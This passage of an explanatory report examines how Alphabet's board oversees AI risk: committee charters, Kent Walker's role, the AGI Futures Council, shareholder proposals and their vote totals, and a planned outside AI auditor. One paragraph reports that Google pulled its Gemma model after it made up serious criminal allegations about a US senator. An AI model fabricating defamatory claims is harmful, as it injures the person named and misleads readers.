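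The move could also give Pichai a larger role in settling disputes between the testers and the developers. Kavukcuoglu could settle them while the team was part of Google DeepMind. Once it belongs to another division, the two groups' reporting lines first meet at Pichai. The division heads would probably resolve most disputes themselves, but any they could not resolve would go to him.

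## What do Alphabet's filings say about the board's oversight of AI?

Alphabet tells shareholders that its whole board is responsible for overseeing AI. The charters of the two board committees that handle most of the company's risks do not mention AI. Alphabet's descriptions of its board committees also do not mention the RSC or the ATRC, the group of executives who once decided Google's hardest AI cases.

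The relevant documents are the proxy statement, the annual report and the board's committee charters. A listed US company sends shareholders a proxy statement before its annual meeting, and it must describe the board's role in overseeing risk and set out the proposals they will vote on. The company's annual report to the regulator, Form 10-K, must include audited accounts and the main risks to the business. A committee charter contains the board's standing instructions to a group of directors, and Nasdaq, the exchange that lists Alphabet's shares, requires one for the audit committee. None of these rules requires a company to name its internal review groups, so the RSC's absence from the documents is only weak evidence about how much it matters.

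### The board and its committees

Alphabet has ten directors. Seven are independent, and the other three are Pichai and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. According to Alphabet's *2024 Proxy Statement* (2024), the full board kept responsibility for strategic, financial and execution risks, including those from new products. It delegated many other risks to an Audit and Compliance Committee, and those listed included data privacy, competition, reputation, and civil and human rights. The committee had the same duties in Alphabet's *Notice of 2025 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2025), and AI was not on its list of risks in either year.

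In October 2025 the board split this committee in two, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). The Audit Committee kept financial matters and the reliability and capacity of Alphabet's infrastructure. A new Risk and Compliance Committee took over legal, policy, reputational and operational risks, and compliance with the law.

| Proxy statement | Committee for legal and reputational risks | Civil and human rights among its listed duties | AI among its listed duties |
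|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Audit and Compliance | Yes | No |
| 2025 | Audit and Compliance | Yes | No |
| 2026 | Risk and Compliance | No | No, but the board told investors that the committee covers AI "as needed" |

The split added no new directors, and the same three sit on both committees: Roger Ferguson, a former vice-chairman of the US Federal Reserve, who chairs both; Marty Chávez, a former chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs; and Robin Washington, president of the software company Salesforce. The split may have given them more time for risks outside finance, since the old committee's meetings had risen from eight in 2023 to eleven in 2024. The new committee met once in 2025, having existed for only the last ten weeks of the year. The 2027 proxy statement should show more clearly how active it is.

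AI may not have been the main reason for the change. Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Is Rethinking Board Risk Oversight* discussed standalone risk committees alongside Alphabet's settlement agreement with investors, and described the agreement as a sign that investors wanted to temper an aggressive competitive culture.

The board also has an Executive Committee, made up of Page, Brin and Pichai. It held no meetings in 2023, 2024 or 2025, though it might seem the natural place to settle an urgent question about a Gemini model.

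### What the two charters cover

The new committee's charter, published on Alphabet's *Risk and Compliance Committee* page and dated 22 October 2025, does not mention AI or civil and human rights. Alphabet's *Audit Committee Charter*, which the board revised the same day, does not mention them either.

The Risk and Compliance Committee has enough power to investigate an AI problem. It can see all of Alphabet's books and records, question any employee, and hire its own advisers at the company's expense. Managers responsible for risk may contact it at any time. It must meet at least four times a year and review what Alphabet tells investors about these risks.

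Under its charter, the committee is not responsible for risks that the full board or another committee oversees directly. The board says it oversees AI itself, so a strict reading of the charter could exclude AI from the committee's responsibilities. The board evidently reads it more loosely, since it told shareholders in 2026 that the committee's work includes AI-related risks "as needed".

In practice, the full board probably discusses AI strategy and the committee handles matters such as a lawsuit over Gemini or a regulator's investigation. It is less clear who would oversee the response to a model that had become dangerously good at hacking. The committee is responsible for operational and reputational risks like this one, but whether to release the model would also be a strategic question for the full board.

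### The executive who links them

The clearest link between Google's internal councils and the board is Kent Walker, Alphabet's chief legal officer and president of global affairs. Alphabet wrote in 2026 that the board's Risk and Compliance Committee regularly meets key managers in private, including the chief legal officer when appropriate. Walker also co-chairs the Trust & Compliance Council, one of three bodies that Google DeepMind said in February 2025 might approve its plans for dangerous models.

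Walker's biographies in Alphabet's proxy statements also confirm that Google had an AI Responsibility Council. The 2024 biography lists him as the council's co-chair. The 2025 biography lists him as co-chair of both that council and the Trust & Compliance Council, and the 2026 biography mentions only the Trust & Compliance Council. Google may have merged the two councils, closed the AI Responsibility Council or given Walker's seat to someone else, or Alphabet may have shortened the biography.

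Alphabet had already added responsible AI development to the list of work Walker's teams do by April 2026, four months before news broke that Google was moving Google DeepMind's responsibility team into global affairs. If the move went ahead as planned, Walker, who can brief the directors on AI risk, now also oversees some of the people who test for it. He could bring their findings to the board without going through the managers who build Gemini. However, Alphabet does not say that he has to, and the directors might hear only his version of any disagreement.

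### The AGI Futures Council

Members of Alphabet's board also sit with Google's senior managers on the AGI Futures Council, a group that considers the long-term risks and opportunities of AGI. The council makes recommendations but does not approve launches.

The AGI Futures Council is not one of the board's five standing committees, all of which have published charters. It is probably one of the "various internal committees" that Alphabet mentioned in 2026 when describing how senior managers and directors oversee AI risk. Alphabet did not name those committees or the directors who sit on them.

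Directors usually depend on what managers choose to show them, but in a mixed group like this they can ask questions while a policy is still being developed. They may then find it harder to judge the policy independently, because they helped write it. Without a published charter or list of members, shareholders can't tell whether the directors on this council also sit on the Risk and Compliance Committee, or whether the council's advice ever reaches the full board.

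### Which AI risks does Alphabet disclose?

Alphabet acknowledged that its AI work may create risks related to harmful content, inaccuracies, discrimination, intellectual property, defamation, privacy and cybersecurity, and that its use of AI could lead to competitive harm, regulatory action and legal liability. Investors quoted this passage in their 2026 proposal without naming the filing, but companies put this kind of warning in the risk factors of a Form 10-K.

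Some of these risks have already caused problems. In October 2025, Google removed its Gemma model from AI Studio, a platform for developers, after a US senator said the model had made up serious criminal allegations about her. Another group of investors cited the case in 2026 when they asked for an outside assessment of AI-generated misinformation. They also listed lawsuits in three parts of the United States and in Brazil over false statements by Google's AI.

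The quoted passage does not mention the most severe dangers covered by Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, such as biological attacks or a model that escapes human control. The omission is understandable, because risk factors are about what could hurt the company and its shareholders, and "other issues" at the end of Alphabet's list could cover almost anything. But an investor would learn more about those dangers from the framework than from this warning.

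### The dispute over the charters

Investors have twice asked Alphabet to put AI oversight in a committee's charter. In *AI Principles and Board Oversight* (2024), supporters of the first proposal argued that AI was too important to the company to leave out of the charter. They could not tell how the board settled conflicts between the AI Principles and Alphabet's financial goals. They also pointed out that many shareholders own stakes in hundreds of companies, so harm from Alphabet's AI elsewhere in the economy could cost them money even if Alphabet does well.

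The 2025 ballot had no proposal of this kind. The second came in 2026 from the Shareholder Association for Research & Education, acting for the pension plan of the United Church of Canada. The association asked the board to make the Audit Committee formally responsible for overseeing AI, especially risks to human rights. The committee would review Alphabet's AI policies and how the company carried them out, and discuss significant matters with the full board.

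These investors particularly objected to the October 2025 reorganisation. They said it had removed the oversight of civil and human rights that the board added to the old committee's charter in 2020, leaving an "accountability gap" just as Alphabet was spending heavily on AI. They are right that neither current charter mentions the subject, but slightly wrong that Alphabet removed it from both, because the Risk and Compliance Committee's charter was new.

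The board recommended a vote against the 2026 proposal and gave several reasons:

- The full board already oversees AI, including its human rights risks, and regularly discusses AI strategy at length. Responsibility therefore lies with every director rather than a single committee.
- AI affects many kinds of risk, from privacy to child welfare, and broad charters let the committees adapt as these risks change.
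- The directors have enough technical and scientific expertise to do this without more prescriptive instructions.
- Google already publishes annual reports on responsible AI, as well as technical reports and model cards, which describe individual models and their test results.

The first reason is the strongest, because AI now affects almost everything Alphabet does and it would be odd for seven of the ten directors to leave it to the other three. But under the proposal, a committee would have done the detailed work and still brought significant matters to the full board, which is how Alphabet already handles financial reporting.

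The argument about expertise is true of the board as a whole but less so of the relevant committee, the Risk and Compliance Committee. John Hennessy, the board's chair, is a computer scientist who has won the Turing Award, the field's highest honour, and Frances Arnold, another director, is a biochemist at the California Institute of Technology. Neither sits on the committee, though any director may attend its meetings. The committee's members mostly come from finance, although Chávez also has a master's degree in computer science and co-founded a software company.

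The investors also named Microsoft, Cisco, eBay and Comcast as companies that had assigned AI oversight to a board committee. The board's reply listed the directors' qualifications but did not address the comparison. It also gave no example of an AI decision the directors had changed, which would have supported its case better than the list did.

The Audit Committee was an awkward choice by the investors because, by the time shareholders voted, it dealt mainly with finance and infrastructure. The Risk and Compliance Committee would have suited AI better. Adding AI to either committee's charter would not guarantee good oversight, but shareholders would at least know which directors to hold responsible.

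### How shareholders voted

Both proposals failed by a wide margin. The first received 7.4% support. Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2024), a notice to the regulator, recorded 934,927,468 votes for it, 11,693,251,050 against and 24,277,757 abstentions. In 2026 support fell to 3.73%, or about 461 million votes, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), a data vendor's analysis of the official results.

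The founders' shares lower these percentages. Each Class B share carries ten votes, compared with one for an ordinary Class A share. Page and Brin own most of the Class B shares, which gave them 52.7% of all votes in April 2026. No proposal can pass if they both vote against it.

Alphabet publishes how many shares its founders own but not how each shareholder voted. Both founders are directors, and the board opposed the two proposals, so the founders very probably voted against them. Excluding their votes gives a rough estimate of support among the other shareholders.

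| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for | 935 million | 461 million |
| All votes, including abstentions | 12,652 million | 12,370 million |
| Official support | 7.4% | 3.7% |
| Founders' votes | 7,525 million | 7,480 million |
| Votes from everyone else | 5,127 million | 4,890 million |
| Estimated support among everyone else | 18% | 9% |

For 2026, subtracting the founders' 7,480 million votes from the total of 12,370 million leaves 4,890 million from other shareholders. The 461 million votes for the proposal are about 9% of these, or less if the founders did not vote all their shares. The vendor estimates 11.5% because it excludes all Class B votes, including those of other holders. On either estimate, the proposal lacked majority support among other shareholders, so the founders' votes did not cause its defeat.

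Support probably halved mainly because shareholders became less willing to back AI proposals in general. Support for proposals about AI-generated misinformation fell by a similar proportion, from 17.6% in 2024 to 9.3% in 2026, although the reorganisation was much less relevant to those proposals. The new committee may also have satisfied some investors. In both years, shareholders preferred asking for a report to changing a charter.

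The 2026 proposal, at least in the version that shareholders voted on, could not have led Alphabet to create the Risk and Compliance Committee, because it contains criticism of the changes made in October 2025. The vendor's analysis suggests that the proposal did lead to the committee's creation.

The low vote may also let Alphabet keep similar proposals off the ballot for the next few years. US rules let a company temporarily exclude a proposal if a similar one recently won too little support, and 3.73% is below the lowest threshold, which is 5%.

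### An outside auditor

On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Google and five other companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The agreement sets dates for voluntary commitments that the companies signed with President Trump in September. As of 5 December, the deadline had not passed.

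Minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the companies are due to have their auditors in place. The auditors may therefore start work before they know exactly what to check.

If Google's AI auditor reports only to Google's managers, Alphabet's directors will still depend on those managers to tell them what it finds. Alphabet's financial auditors answer directly to the board's Audit Committee, which hires them, sets their pay and settles their disagreements with management. The Risk and Compliance Committee could oversee an AI auditor in the same way, since its charter already lets it hire outside advisers.
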